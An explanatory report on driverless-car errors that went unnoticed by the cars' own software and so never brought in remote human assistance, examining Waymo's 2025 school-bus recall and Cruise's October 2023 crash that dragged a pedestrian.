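# Robotaxi failures that never triggered a request for human help

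## How a robotaxi asks for human help, and what counts as a failure it did not notice

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with no human driver on board. In the United States, the companies that run robotaxis also employ people at remote centres who can advise a car in difficulty. This usually happens when the car's software detects a problem and sends them a question. Some errors never lead to a question, because the software that makes the error is also the software that would have to detect it.

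On 22 September 2025 a car belonging to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop arm, the hinged sign that orders other traffic to wait. Waymo explained the behaviour that December in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle defects. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could determine, while yielding, that the car was impeding the bus, and it then "reasoned that it should proceed". That conclusion was wrong, but no collision followed, and Waymo described no broken part.

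### The driving system and its remote advisers

Engineers call the hardware and software that do all the driving an automated driving system, or ADS. The term comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, which applies it only to systems that can perform the entire driving task "on a sustained basis". Waymo classifies its ADS as Level 4 on the standard's scale of 0 to 5, meaning no human has to stand by to take over as long as the car stays within set areas and conditions.

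An ADS works in three stages. Perception identifies objects from camera and other sensor data, such as a bus, its flashing lights and its stop arm. Prediction estimates what each road user will do over the next few seconds. Planning then picks a path and a speed. An error can occur at any stage, and the later stages rely on the output of the earlier ones. In the school-bus case, perception seems to have worked, since the car slowed. Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release that had changed the prediction method.

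Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle while the vehicle stays in control of the driving. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The car sends a question about which lane the cones close. An agent looks at live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D rendering of what the car has perceived, rewinds the footage if necessary, and answers. Agents can mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, propose a path. The car checks each suggestion against its own view of the road and can refuse it.

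These agents are not expected to prevent crashes. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance. Response times also suggest that agents would often be too late. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff, and Waymo replied that advice arrives, on average, "a matter of seconds" after a request. At 25 mph, a car travels about 110 feet in three seconds.

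Remote staff do not drive the cars, with narrow exceptions. Tesla told the senator that, as a last resort, its staff can take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but its staff had never used it outside training. Whether remote staff count as drivers is also disputed. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in self-driving vehicle safety, argued that Waymo's assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though they do not steer remotely. He has a point when an agent's answer decides whether the car moves, but even then the agent gets involved only after the car has contacted remote staff.

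Waymo's agents answer questions from the cars but do not watch them. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. After each answer, the agent returns to a common pool and waits for a question from any car. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, likewise limits its specialists to answering requests from a truck (Aurora, 2026). Tesla's staff also answer calls from riders. Zoox wrote that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a request arrives.

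A help request is a question that the vehicle sends to remote assistance because its software determines that it needs a human decision. Without that determination, the vehicle normally does not contact an agent.

### What sets off a request

A trigger is the condition in the software that causes a help request. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), guidance from an industry consortium, uses the word for circumstances beyond what the automated driving system (ADS) was designed to handle. The companies' own accounts mostly describe low confidence, where confidence is the probability or score that the software attaches to its own judgment. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that such cars generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure. Lack of progress is another trigger. For example, a Motional car in a blocked pickup lane may receive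 a suggestion to change lanes twice instead of waiting for the traffic to clear. A detected fault can also lead to contact, since Tesla's staff can order a system reboot, which would have little use if they were never contacted about faults. The last trigger is a detected collision, after which a Waymo car alerts remote staff in about a tenth of a second.

All of these conditions depend on something the software can measure. A car meets none of them if its hardware is healthy, it is moving freely, it has hit nothing, and it gives a high score to a wrong judgment. Waymo says its ADS may also send a question about an ambiguous situation even when it can proceed confidently, but the software still has to class the situation as ambiguous.

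The fallback has the same limit, because it does not help a car whose software has registered no reason to stop. An ADS that cannot continue is designed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, after a fault or a crash. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff noted in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that this typically means the car pulls over to the side of the road. Aurora requires its trucks to do something similar if a specialist fails to answer. Koopman (2024) warned in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* against taking the term "minimal risk" literally, because the standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest risk available.

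Outsiders cannot tell how often the triggers fire, because all seven companies refused to tell the senator how frequently they use remote assistance. Motional instead gave a breakdown by cause, in which unusual static obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by March 2026. Waymo wrote that its ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. Neither disclosure includes the number of errors that produced no request.

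### Errors with and without a request

Whether the ADS errs and whether it sends a request are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| | Help request | No help request |
|---|---|---|
| No error by the ADS | A Waymo car that can handle a dark traffic signal still sends a question to confirm (San Francisco, December 2025) | A Waymo car correctly follows a crossing guard's directions |
| Error by the ADS | A Waymo car stops for a school bus, sends a question, receives a wrong answer and passes the bus (Austin, January 2026) | A Waymo car slows for a school bus, then passes it (September 2025; the absence of a request is inferred) |

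Requests for help can cause delays even when the car has made no error. During a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. The company had designed them to treat such signals as four-way stops, but some still sent requests for confirmation. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the spike in requests created a backlog, and that slow responses added to congestion in some places. Its remedy was to give the cars information about outages so that they would proceed "more decisively". This is sensible when the car would have been right without help, but it also removes a human check when the car is wrong.

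In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman said the danger is a vehicle that should have called for help but instead "is driving confused without realizing it". He does not regard frequent requests as a safety problem. Similarly, this report defines an unrecognised failure as an error by the ADS that the ADS does not identify in time to stop or ask for help.

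Such failures belong in the bottom right cell of the table, which also includes errors the system caught without requesting help. For example, an ADS may pick a bad path, detect the mistake a moment later and brake without contacting anyone. The definition therefore depends on whether the system recognized its error, and a missing request is only evidence that it did not.

A request can also come too late. Suppose a car enters a closed lane, meets oncoming traffic and only then sends a question. A log would show the request, but no agent could answer it in the time left, and stopping earlier would have avoided the danger. This counts as an unrecognised failure because the software did not identify the error in time for that to help.

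Crash notices are easy to mistake for requests for help. A message is only a notice, however quickly it arrives, if no answer could change what the car does next. Waymo's cars alert remote staff so that they can confirm a collision, but the company designed the cars to pull over whether or not staff confirm it. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, then a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, sent a collision video within seconds of striking a pedestrian, and by Koopman's account it was already pulling over when remote staff connected. A car can send an automatic notice like this and still have a failure it did not recognise, because its software can detect a collision but misidentify what kind it was.

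The Austin case was not a failure to ask for help, because the software stopped the car and sought a human decision. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal body, recorded both the question and the agent's "No" in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The agent's answer was wrong, and the ADS, which was supposed to be able to reject bad advice, did not reject it. Grouping this case with cars that never sent a question would hide the difference between failing to ask for help and getting a wrong answer, even though the ADS's failure to reject the advice could also be called unrecognised.

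A failure can also go unrecognised when the software detects a hazard but wrongly classifies it as passable. An ADS may detect standing water, classify it as safe to cross and drive the car into a flooded road. This counts as an unrecognised failure because the system detected the water but not its own error. The school bus case of September 2025 is similar, since the car slowed for the bus and so must have detected it.

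### What a recall report can establish

Much of the public evidence about these errors comes from recall reports, in which manufacturers formally notify NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. They are officially called Part 573 reports, after the federal regulation that requires them. The remedy in a robotaxi recall is usually a software update, so the cars don't have to return to a workshop.

Waymo's school-bus report is four pages long. It gives the number of vehicles (3,067), describes the defect and the risk, and includes a dated chronology and the remedy, which Waymo had already installed in every affected car. Waymo left blank the form's spaces for the cause and for any warning that might precede the defect. The form has no space for remote assistance, and Waymo did not mention it.

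Waymo's report does not establish that the cars sent no requests for help. A week before Waymo submitted it, NHTSA separately asked the company, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, provide video of any remote involvement, and give the time at which the system requested assistance in each driverless incident. NHTSA had good reason to ask, since an encounter with a school bus did produce a request in the Austin case.

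The answers may exist without being public. In a related NHTSA investigation about school zones, the public copy of Waymo's reply includes the agency's question about the time of each request, but the response is blank. Waymo also told Senator Markey that its incident-level logs were confidential business information.

A claim that a car sent no request for help should be labeled as either documented or inferred. It is documented if an investigator, a regulator or the company has said so, or if a published log or timeline shows it. It is inferred if it rests only on a description of how the software reached its decision.

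The car in the 22 September 2025 incident probably did not request help, but this is inferred from Waymo's account, which attributed the decision to proceed to the ADS alone and described no human step. Waymo also told the senator in its letter that its cars sometimes send questions even when they can proceed confidently, and that they usually resolve those questions before anyone replies. The car could therefore have sent a question about the bus and driven on without waiting for the answer.

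## Cruise, October 2023: a collision read as a side impact

Much more is public about Cruise's October 2023 crash than about Waymo's incidents with school buses. The record is 195 pages long and gives the times of the main events to a tenth of a second or better.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, in downtown San Francisco, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her with its front bumper, ran over her and stopped. Its software detected the collision but classified it as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull over after a side impact. It drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath it.

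This account relies on two documents that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in the state. The longer one is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what Cruise had told regulators. The other, its appendix, is an analysis of the crash's technical causes by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Neither is as independent as an NTSB report, since Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Exponent worked for Cruise using Cruise's data. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) complained that Cruise had redacted even the number of cameras on the car, but the redactions that matter more here cover much of how the software classified collisions. Koopman's paper on the crash merges the timelines from both documents, but he worked from the same redacted text.

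### The crash, second by second

The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian. Most come from Exponent, and Koopman read the two earliest speeds off Exponent's graphs.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, picks up the pedestrian, and the software starts to track her | Slowing for a red light |
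| −7.9 | She enters the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and walks into the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
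| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car | Moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds puts the car into a fault state | Moving |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

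The Cruise car sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds the woman was crossing its lane. Its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. Koopman argued that accelerating may still have broken a California rule that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down.

At −4.8 seconds, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. The planning software checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own route but did not consider what would happen if the Nissan hit the pedestrian, so the prediction did not change how the car drove. After the Nissan hit her in view of the Cruise car's cameras, the Cruise car held its speed for about a second and then sped up slightly.

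Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided contact if it had sent a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane. It sent the command about half a second later and had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her. Cruise gave a more flattering account in a blog post, which the state analyst Ashlyn Kong reproduced in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (2023). According to the post, the car responded within 460 milliseconds, faster than most human drivers, and braked aggressively. Koopman noted that the car began braking harder than half the force of gravity only after contact.

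The calculation does not by itself show that the collision was avoidable, because no real system could have sent a command the instant she landed. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, and software that braked in response to a collision in the next lane would have had that time to act. Exponent wrote in its summary that contact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but this is hard to reconcile with its own calculation.

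### From a lost track to a pullover

Cruise's software had steadily tracked the pedestrian, estimating her position and heading, since before she reached the intersection. Once the Nissan struck her and carried her on its hood and roof, tracking became intermittent, and the software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car braked only because the software still registered occupied space in front of it. Koopman compared this behaviour to forgetting that a pedestrian was nearby.

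The car moved off because its software got the pedestrian's position wrong. Exponent ruled out the possibility that it moved because the software no longer identified her as a person. After a collision, Cruise's software put motor vehicles and other large objects in one group and treated everything else as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. An unidentified object therefore got the same response as a pedestrian.

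Just before contact, the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar sensors. They could detect only one raised leg, bent up and out toward the next lane. From this limited data, Cruise's collision detection system had to classify the impact as front, rear, left side or right side. It relied on the object's track from just before the impact, which wrongly placed her beside the car. The system therefore recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

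The system graded each collision by how likely it was to injure someone, using the type of object and the location of the impact, among other things, and this grade determined what the car did next. A frontal collision with a pedestrian would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision counted as less severe and triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over and stops in the lane nearest the edge of the road. This makes some sense, since a person brushed by the side of a car is probably not in front of its wheels. Cruise redacted Exponent's discussion of the actual justification.

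Even so, the car should have stayed where it was. It had stopped in the outermost lane, with only a cycle lane between it and the kerb, so it met the location requirement for the manoeuvre it was about to begin. But Cruise's stored semantic map, which labels lanes and their edges, had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the position and drove the car forward to find another place to stop.

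In its summary of the findings, Cruise called the map error a contributing factor and not a leading cause. That ranking is questionable, because the dragging seems to have needed both errors. The map error would not have mattered if the software had located the impact correctly. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed where it was, with the woman under it and the collision still recorded as a side impact. The same misclassification could therefore occur elsewhere without causing harm or attracting attention.

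Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car had flagged one of its front cameras for recalibration that morning, but technicians finished the work almost ten hours before the crash. Koopman calls this kind of error a functional insufficiency, meaning that every component works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. Such an error does not set off a fault trigger until it causes something that resembles a fault.

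### Signs of a person under the car

The best evidence was video from a wide-angle camera on the left side of the car, which showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the moment of contact until the car came to rest. According to Exponent, the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

The software also had the history of the previous half-minute. It had tracked a pedestrian through the intersection, lost track of her a few feet from the car, and then registered a collision with something it could not identify. Koopman argued that, given this history, the car should have needed at least an override from remote staff before moving any further.

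The car's anti-lock brakes activated 0.23 seconds after contact, as its left front wheel ran over the pedestrian. About two seconds after the car started moving again, its traction control system intervened because her body was resisting its motion.

Most of these signals could have a harmless explanation on their own, but together they are much harder to explain. Anti-lock brakes can activate in any hard stop, and the software can lose track of a pedestrian who steps behind a van. Nothing in the published analysis indicates that the software combined the signals or revised its finding of a side impact. A check that relied on the same faulty track would have repeated the mistake.

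On 3 October, NHTSA officials asked whether remote staff and the car's sensors could each detect that a pedestrian was trapped. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, answered yes to both. This was correct in the sense that the cameras had recorded the pedestrian's legs, but the software never recognized from the recording that someone was under the car.

The pedestrian's legs had caught at the left rear wheel, which turned at a different rate from the other three. At 5.8 seconds, the accumulated difference put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, defined as having one or more "latched failures", or malfunctions that the system has registered and not cleared. So the software stopped the car because of an apparent malfunction in the car itself. Exponent described this as an immediate stop. Koopman disagreed, because Cruise had described the relevant mode as slowing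 the car gradually, and this car took another three seconds to stop.

Without the wheel slip, the car might have kept looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet. It was, but the car stopped because of the wheel slip, not because the software had understood the crash. By this report's definition, the failure was still unrecognised after the car had stopped.

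### What the remote staff saw, and when

Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona. Within seconds of the collision, the car sent them a three-second video of it, and within five seconds they had a live video and audio connection. By then the car was already moving. One operator later said they could "see and hear the bumps", and another recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

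These accounts are second-hand, from notes that a Cruise employee took more than a week later. When Quinn Emanuel approached the two operators, one declined an interview and the other did not respond. The first operator described the pedestrian as flung onto the hood of the Cruise car, but Exponent's technical analysis concluded that she had landed face down on the road before the car reached her. The accounts do fit the measured times on the most important point here, that the car was moving when staff connected.

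If the staff connected at the five-second mark, the car had less than four seconds left to travel. Exponent allowed a driver two to three seconds just to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and the remote staff were viewing an unfamiliar scene on a slight delay, so they had almost no chance to stop the dragging.

Cruise's design also did not require approval from remote assistance staff. The car stood still for a twentieth of a second before it set off, too short a time for anyone to make a decision. One sentence in Quinn Emanuel's report could mislead readers into thinking a person chose the response, because it attributes to remote assistance the judgment that the crash was a "minor collision", for which a pullover was allowed. Both Exponent and Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attribute the choice to the software.

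Documents show that the car moved without a human decision. We can infer fairly safely that it had not sent a question first, because the published timeline includes only a connection and a video, which was just a crash notice. However, Cruise redacted much of the description of its collision protocol, so this is not certain. In Koopman's view, the car should have sought help before moving but instead went ahead on its own.

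Cruise's first description to the state commission obscured the difference. According to Kong, a Cruise manager said by phone on 3 October that the car had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance, which implied that it then waited for advice.

Once the car was at rest, emergency crews spoke to the remote staff through it and repeatedly told them not to move it. Koopman found no indication that the remote centre had called the emergency services. A bystander called them within about two minutes.

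### The comparison with a human driver

Exponent concluded that an alert and attentive driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. It stated this in a single sentence, without the kind of reaction-time research it cited for the moments before contact. The conclusion is still credible, in part because Exponent was working for Cruise and the concession went against its client's interest. The driver also would not have needed to know exactly where the woman was, only that the car had just hit something and that a person who had been in front of it was now out of sight.

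Exponent's claim concerns an attentive driver who behaves reasonably, so the driver of the Nissan, who hit a person and fled, is not a counterexample.

For the car's first contact with the woman, Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed a driver two to three seconds to respond to the Nissan's collision, plus a little over a second to brake. A driver who responded in two seconds would have been braking 0.9 seconds before the moment of impact, which by Exponent's own stopping calculation is just early enough to avoid her. But most of the two-to-three-second range is too slow, and some drivers would not have noticed the Nissan's collision at all, so the conclusion probably stands.

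Koopman objected to Exponent's choice of standard. Companies promote robotaxis as having better sensors and faster reactions than people, and this car accelerated toward a pedestrian, relying on its predictions. When it failed to brake in time, Exponent compared it with a person of ordinary reflexes. His objection is fair, but it applies mostly to the first contact. After the car stopped, reflexes no longer mattered, and the car did worse than Exponent's ordinary attentive driver.

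Cruise's main defence was that another driver had caused the crash. The police found the Nissan's driver most at fault but also cited the pedestrian. Cruise simulated the crash with one of its own cars in the Nissan's place, and the car detected the pedestrian and avoided her. Smith, who was no defender of the company, also thought "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" was an unfairly incomplete description, because a human driver had struck her first and fled.

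All this explains why the woman was lying in front of the Cruise car, but not why the car stopped and then drove on. Cruise wrote in its recall report that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. It did not list a second vehicle as a condition, so the car could have responded the same way after hitting someone who had tripped in the road.

How much the dragging added to her injuries is less certain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, wrote that the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. Koopman was certain that the dragging made her injuries much worse.

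### The pullover and the minimal risk condition

In the blog post that Kong reproduced, Cruise explained the pullover by citing California regulations, which it said require its cars to manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition after a collision. It makes sense to clear the road after a crash, because a stationary car can cause another collision or block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had already clashed with Cruise over cars that obstructed traffic and emergency crews, and Koopman suspected that this criticism had encouraged designs that got cars moving again quickly.

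The regulations did not require this car to move. California defined a "minimal risk condition" as a low-risk state that the vehicle resorts to when its automated driving system fails, or when a human driver does not respond properly to a request to take over. That definition does not require the vehicle to be at the roadside, and Cruise's own post listed an immediate stop as one manoeuvre that could achieve the condition.

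The crash supports Koopman's warning against taking the term "minimal risk" literally. At 1.78 seconds the Cruise car had reached a stable stop in an acceptable lane. It then moved again to find a better place to stop, dragging the pedestrian trapped underneath. Koopman proposed that no car should move after a crash until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. He considered blocking traffic acceptable if this required a brief wait for remote staff.

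A five-second wait would have given staff time to connect. Their reported accounts suggest that they saw and heard enough to hold the car, but Cruise's incident team first graded the crash as minor, and on Koopman's reading it based that grade on information from the remote centre. A human check would have improved the woman's chances without guaranteeing the right decision. A rule to stay still after any contact would not have depended on anyone's judgment of the scene.

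### The recall

Cruise's handling of the crash did the company more harm than the crash itself. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October, yet Cruise kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop on impact. In three briefings for officials that day, Cruise tried to show a full video over a faulty connection and did not mention the dragging. The California Public Utilities Commission recorded that Cruise also failed to mention it in a phone call to the commission's analyst. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to deceive regulators, but Smith thought it clear that Cruise had misled the public and that this had at some point become intentional. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet. The chief executive left, nearly a quarter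 of the staff lost their jobs, and by January 2025 the company had stopped doing business.

On 2 November 2023 Cruise submitted a safety recall to NHTSA (23E-086) covering 950 driving systems produced over the previous two years, all running driverless software that included the collision detection system. Cruise described the defect as the car pulling over when it should have remained stationary. After about three weeks of searching past driving data and running simulations, it estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

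The range is wide and rests on Cruise's own modelling. The company had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. A single crash cannot refute the estimate, but it gives no reason to favour the optimistic end.

The remedy was a software update to the collision detection system, which Cruise said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Cruise had already installed the update on its human-supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before resuming service. The recall report does not explain what the update changed. It may have improved how the software located an impact or changed how the car responded to a side impact, and these would protect against different mistakes. The report also does not mention the map error or the blocked lidar. Cruise did not commit to having its cars consult remote staff before moving after a crash.

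A fix should at least give the right result in the one crash already known. It is impossible to tell from the public record whether this one would have worked in others. No version of Cruise's software was operating on public roads when NHTSA closed its investigation on 14 January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

NHTSA had reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five involved collisions, three of which caused injuries. This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's description of the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, unless the agency and the firm counted differently. NHTSA had opened the investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in the road, but the recall dealt only with what the cars did after a crash. On the question of caution, the agency wrote in its closing summary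 only that in each of the five collisions the car took avoiding action but still hit the pedestrian.

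## Waymo and school buses in 2025: a rule against blocking buses overrode the duty to stop

Waymo filed recall 25E084 in December 2025 after its cars slowed or stopped for school buses, as the law requires, but then drove on while the buses were still signalling them to wait. Unlike Cruise's software recall, which followed a severe crash, this one did not follow a crash.

### The duty to stop and stay stopped

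In Texas, where schools recorded most of the known cases from 2025, drivers must stop for any school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to the City of Austin's *Mobility Matters*, this applies whatever the direction of travel or lane layout, and a first offence costs $500 to $1,250. The NTSB describes the offence as a failure to "stop or remain stopped", so a car that stops but then passes the bus while its signals are still on also breaks the law.

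Drivers must remain stopped for as long as the bus's signals require, even if the road looks clear. A child may be about to step out from in front of the bus, where a driver in the next lane cannot see, so drivers who trusted their own view would sometimes be badly wrong.

NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes what cameras on Austin's school buses recorded. Some Waymo cars stopped briefly, then steered around the bus seconds later while its stop arm was still out. Others drove past the first of the bus's two stop arms, halted abruptly alongside, and then passed the second. Some did not stop. Children appeared in six of the videos. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), compared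 the cars to drivers at a stop sign. The comparison fits the cars that paused, since a driver at a stop sign halts, checks that the way is clear and goes. Waymo's recall report explains why those cars did not stay stopped.

### How the defect worked

The trouble started with a feature Waymo designed to keep its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", a class that includes public buses and school buses. The feature is reasonable in itself, since a robotaxi that blocks a city bus delays everyone on board.

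Waymo told NHTSA that earlier software had contained the feature without producing this behaviour. The behaviour appeared with the driverless release of 20 August 2025, which changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. From then on, an encounter with a school bus could go as follows:

1. The car approaches a school bus that has its lights flashing or its stop arm out, and it slows or stops.
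2. While the car is yielding, the software estimates what the bus, or another priority vehicle nearby, is about to do. It wrongly determines that the car may be in the way.
3. The software now has a reason to stay and a reason to move. It puts more weight on getting out of the way.
4. The car drives past the bus.

The software wrongly predicted that the car would hold up the bus, and it put avoiding this ahead of the duty to stop. A school bus with its stop arm out is normally waiting for children, not for a gap in traffic, so the signals that had made the car yield were also evidence against the prediction. Waymo did not explain why the software did not use this evidence.

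The remedy Waymo described changes the software's order of priorities. The ADS now "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over remaining stationary for a school bus with active signals. Waymo did not mention correcting the prediction method, so the software may still wrongly predict that a school bus is trying to pull out, but that prediction should no longer make the car move. If so, Waymo chose well, because a fixed order of priorities also protects against prediction errors that nobody has seen yet, though not against a failure to detect the signals.

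The order of priorities may have been wrong long before August. If Waymo had always let the feature override the duty to wait, the flaw did no visible harm until a new prediction method began giving the feature false conclusions. Such a change is hard to test because engineers could show that the new method predicted traffic better overall and still miss how another part of the software would act on its errors.

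Waymo estimated on the recall form that all 3,067 vehicles had the defect. Unlike one human driver's misunderstanding about school buses, a mistaken rule in a software release affects every car that receives the release.

### Why the car had no reason to ask

None of the usual triggers for a help request was present when the cars passed the buses. The cars had hit nothing, and no component had failed; Waymo stressed that the sensors "remained fully functional."

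Waymo wrote that the behaviour could occur when the ADS determined that it "may be impeding" the bus, which suggests that a mere possibility was enough. The software could have had low confidence that it was blocking the bus and still have clearly favoured moving, since moving would have seemed considerate either way. If so, a trigger tied to uncertainty about the action would not have fired, despite the uncertainty about the bus. Waymo published no confidence scores, so this interpretation rests on the word "may".

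Lack of progress was the one remaining condition that might have brought in a remote agent. A car that waits long enough behind a school bus might eventually request help, but these cars ended the wait by driving on.

The software treated the stopped car as being in the way, and corrected this by driving past the bus. The ADS therefore did have a process for detecting problems caused by its own behaviour, but the process detected a problem that did not exist, and the correction broke the duty to stop. Making the process more sensitive would not have helped, and might have made the cars leave sooner.

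All this makes a help request unlikely, but that is an inference. Even if an agent had been asked whether the bus had active signals, as in the Austin case of January 2026, the question would probably not have exposed the defect. A "yes" would have confirmed information the software already had, because the car was already yielding to the bus.

### From the first event to the recall

The dates matter for deciding which violations the defect can explain.

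| Date in 2025 | Waymo | Schools and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | | Austin's school year begins |
| 20 August | Issues the release with the new prediction method | |
| Mid-September | Has the release in broad use | |
| 22 September | Field monitoring identifies a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded | On the same date, a Waymo car drives around a school bus in Atlanta |
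| 25 September | Receives the first of 12 citations that it later links to the defect | |
| October | Engineers identify the defect and develop a fix | NHTSA opens an investigation on the 17th |
| 29 October | | Austin ISD writes to Waymo about 12 violations |
| 30 October | Decides to deploy the fix outside its normal release schedule | |
| 5 November | Begins installing the fix and writes to Austin ISD | |
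| 14 November | Date of the last of the 12 citations | Date of the last of Austin's 19 violations |
| 17 November | Finishes installing the fix | |
| 20 November | | Austin ISD reports 19 violations |
| 2 December | Decides to conduct a recall | |
| 10 December | Submits recall 25E084 | |

Waymo repaired the first car just over six weeks after the first event that it knows of, and the last car after eight weeks. That is quick by the standards of the car industry, but less so given that children cross in front of school buses twice a day.

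Because the fix was already installed, the recall mainly put the defect on the public record, and Waymo might not have filed it unprompted. In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one eight days later. Waymo attributed the decision to the board's review of the issue, which included data on how often human drivers pass school buses, and did not mention the email. The company announced the recall three days after the board's decision, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* describes it as voluntary.

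Waymo's dealings with the school district are harder to reconcile with its chronology. Its engineers had identified the defect in October, but at a November meeting company officials initially rejected the district's assessment of the incidents, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, also argued that Waymo must have known what its cars were doing because it had paid every ticket on time. This is weaker evidence, because NewsNation reported that the district's lawyers were still asking for $2,100 in unpaid fines in late October, and whoever pays a company's traffic fines may never speak to its engineers.

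### Which of Austin's violations the defect can explain

In its 20 November letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. It said five of these came after Waymo's 5 November letter about software updates, and therefore asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school travel times.

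The defect cannot easily account for all 19 violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the recordings from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the release of 20 August, so a violation on 19 August would predate it by a day. The defect is a possible but not very likely cause of violations in the next few weeks, since Waymo did not use the release broadly until mid-September and knows of no event caused by it before 22 September.

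Waymo's own count supports the same conclusion. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect and did not name the cities. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations were not linked to the defect. The district had also complained of 12 violations in October, but these cannot be the same 12, because Waymo's run to the middle of November. Some of the remaining seven may predate the release. Others may have had a different cause, or Waymo may not have matched them to its logs by December. The recall report does not explain them.

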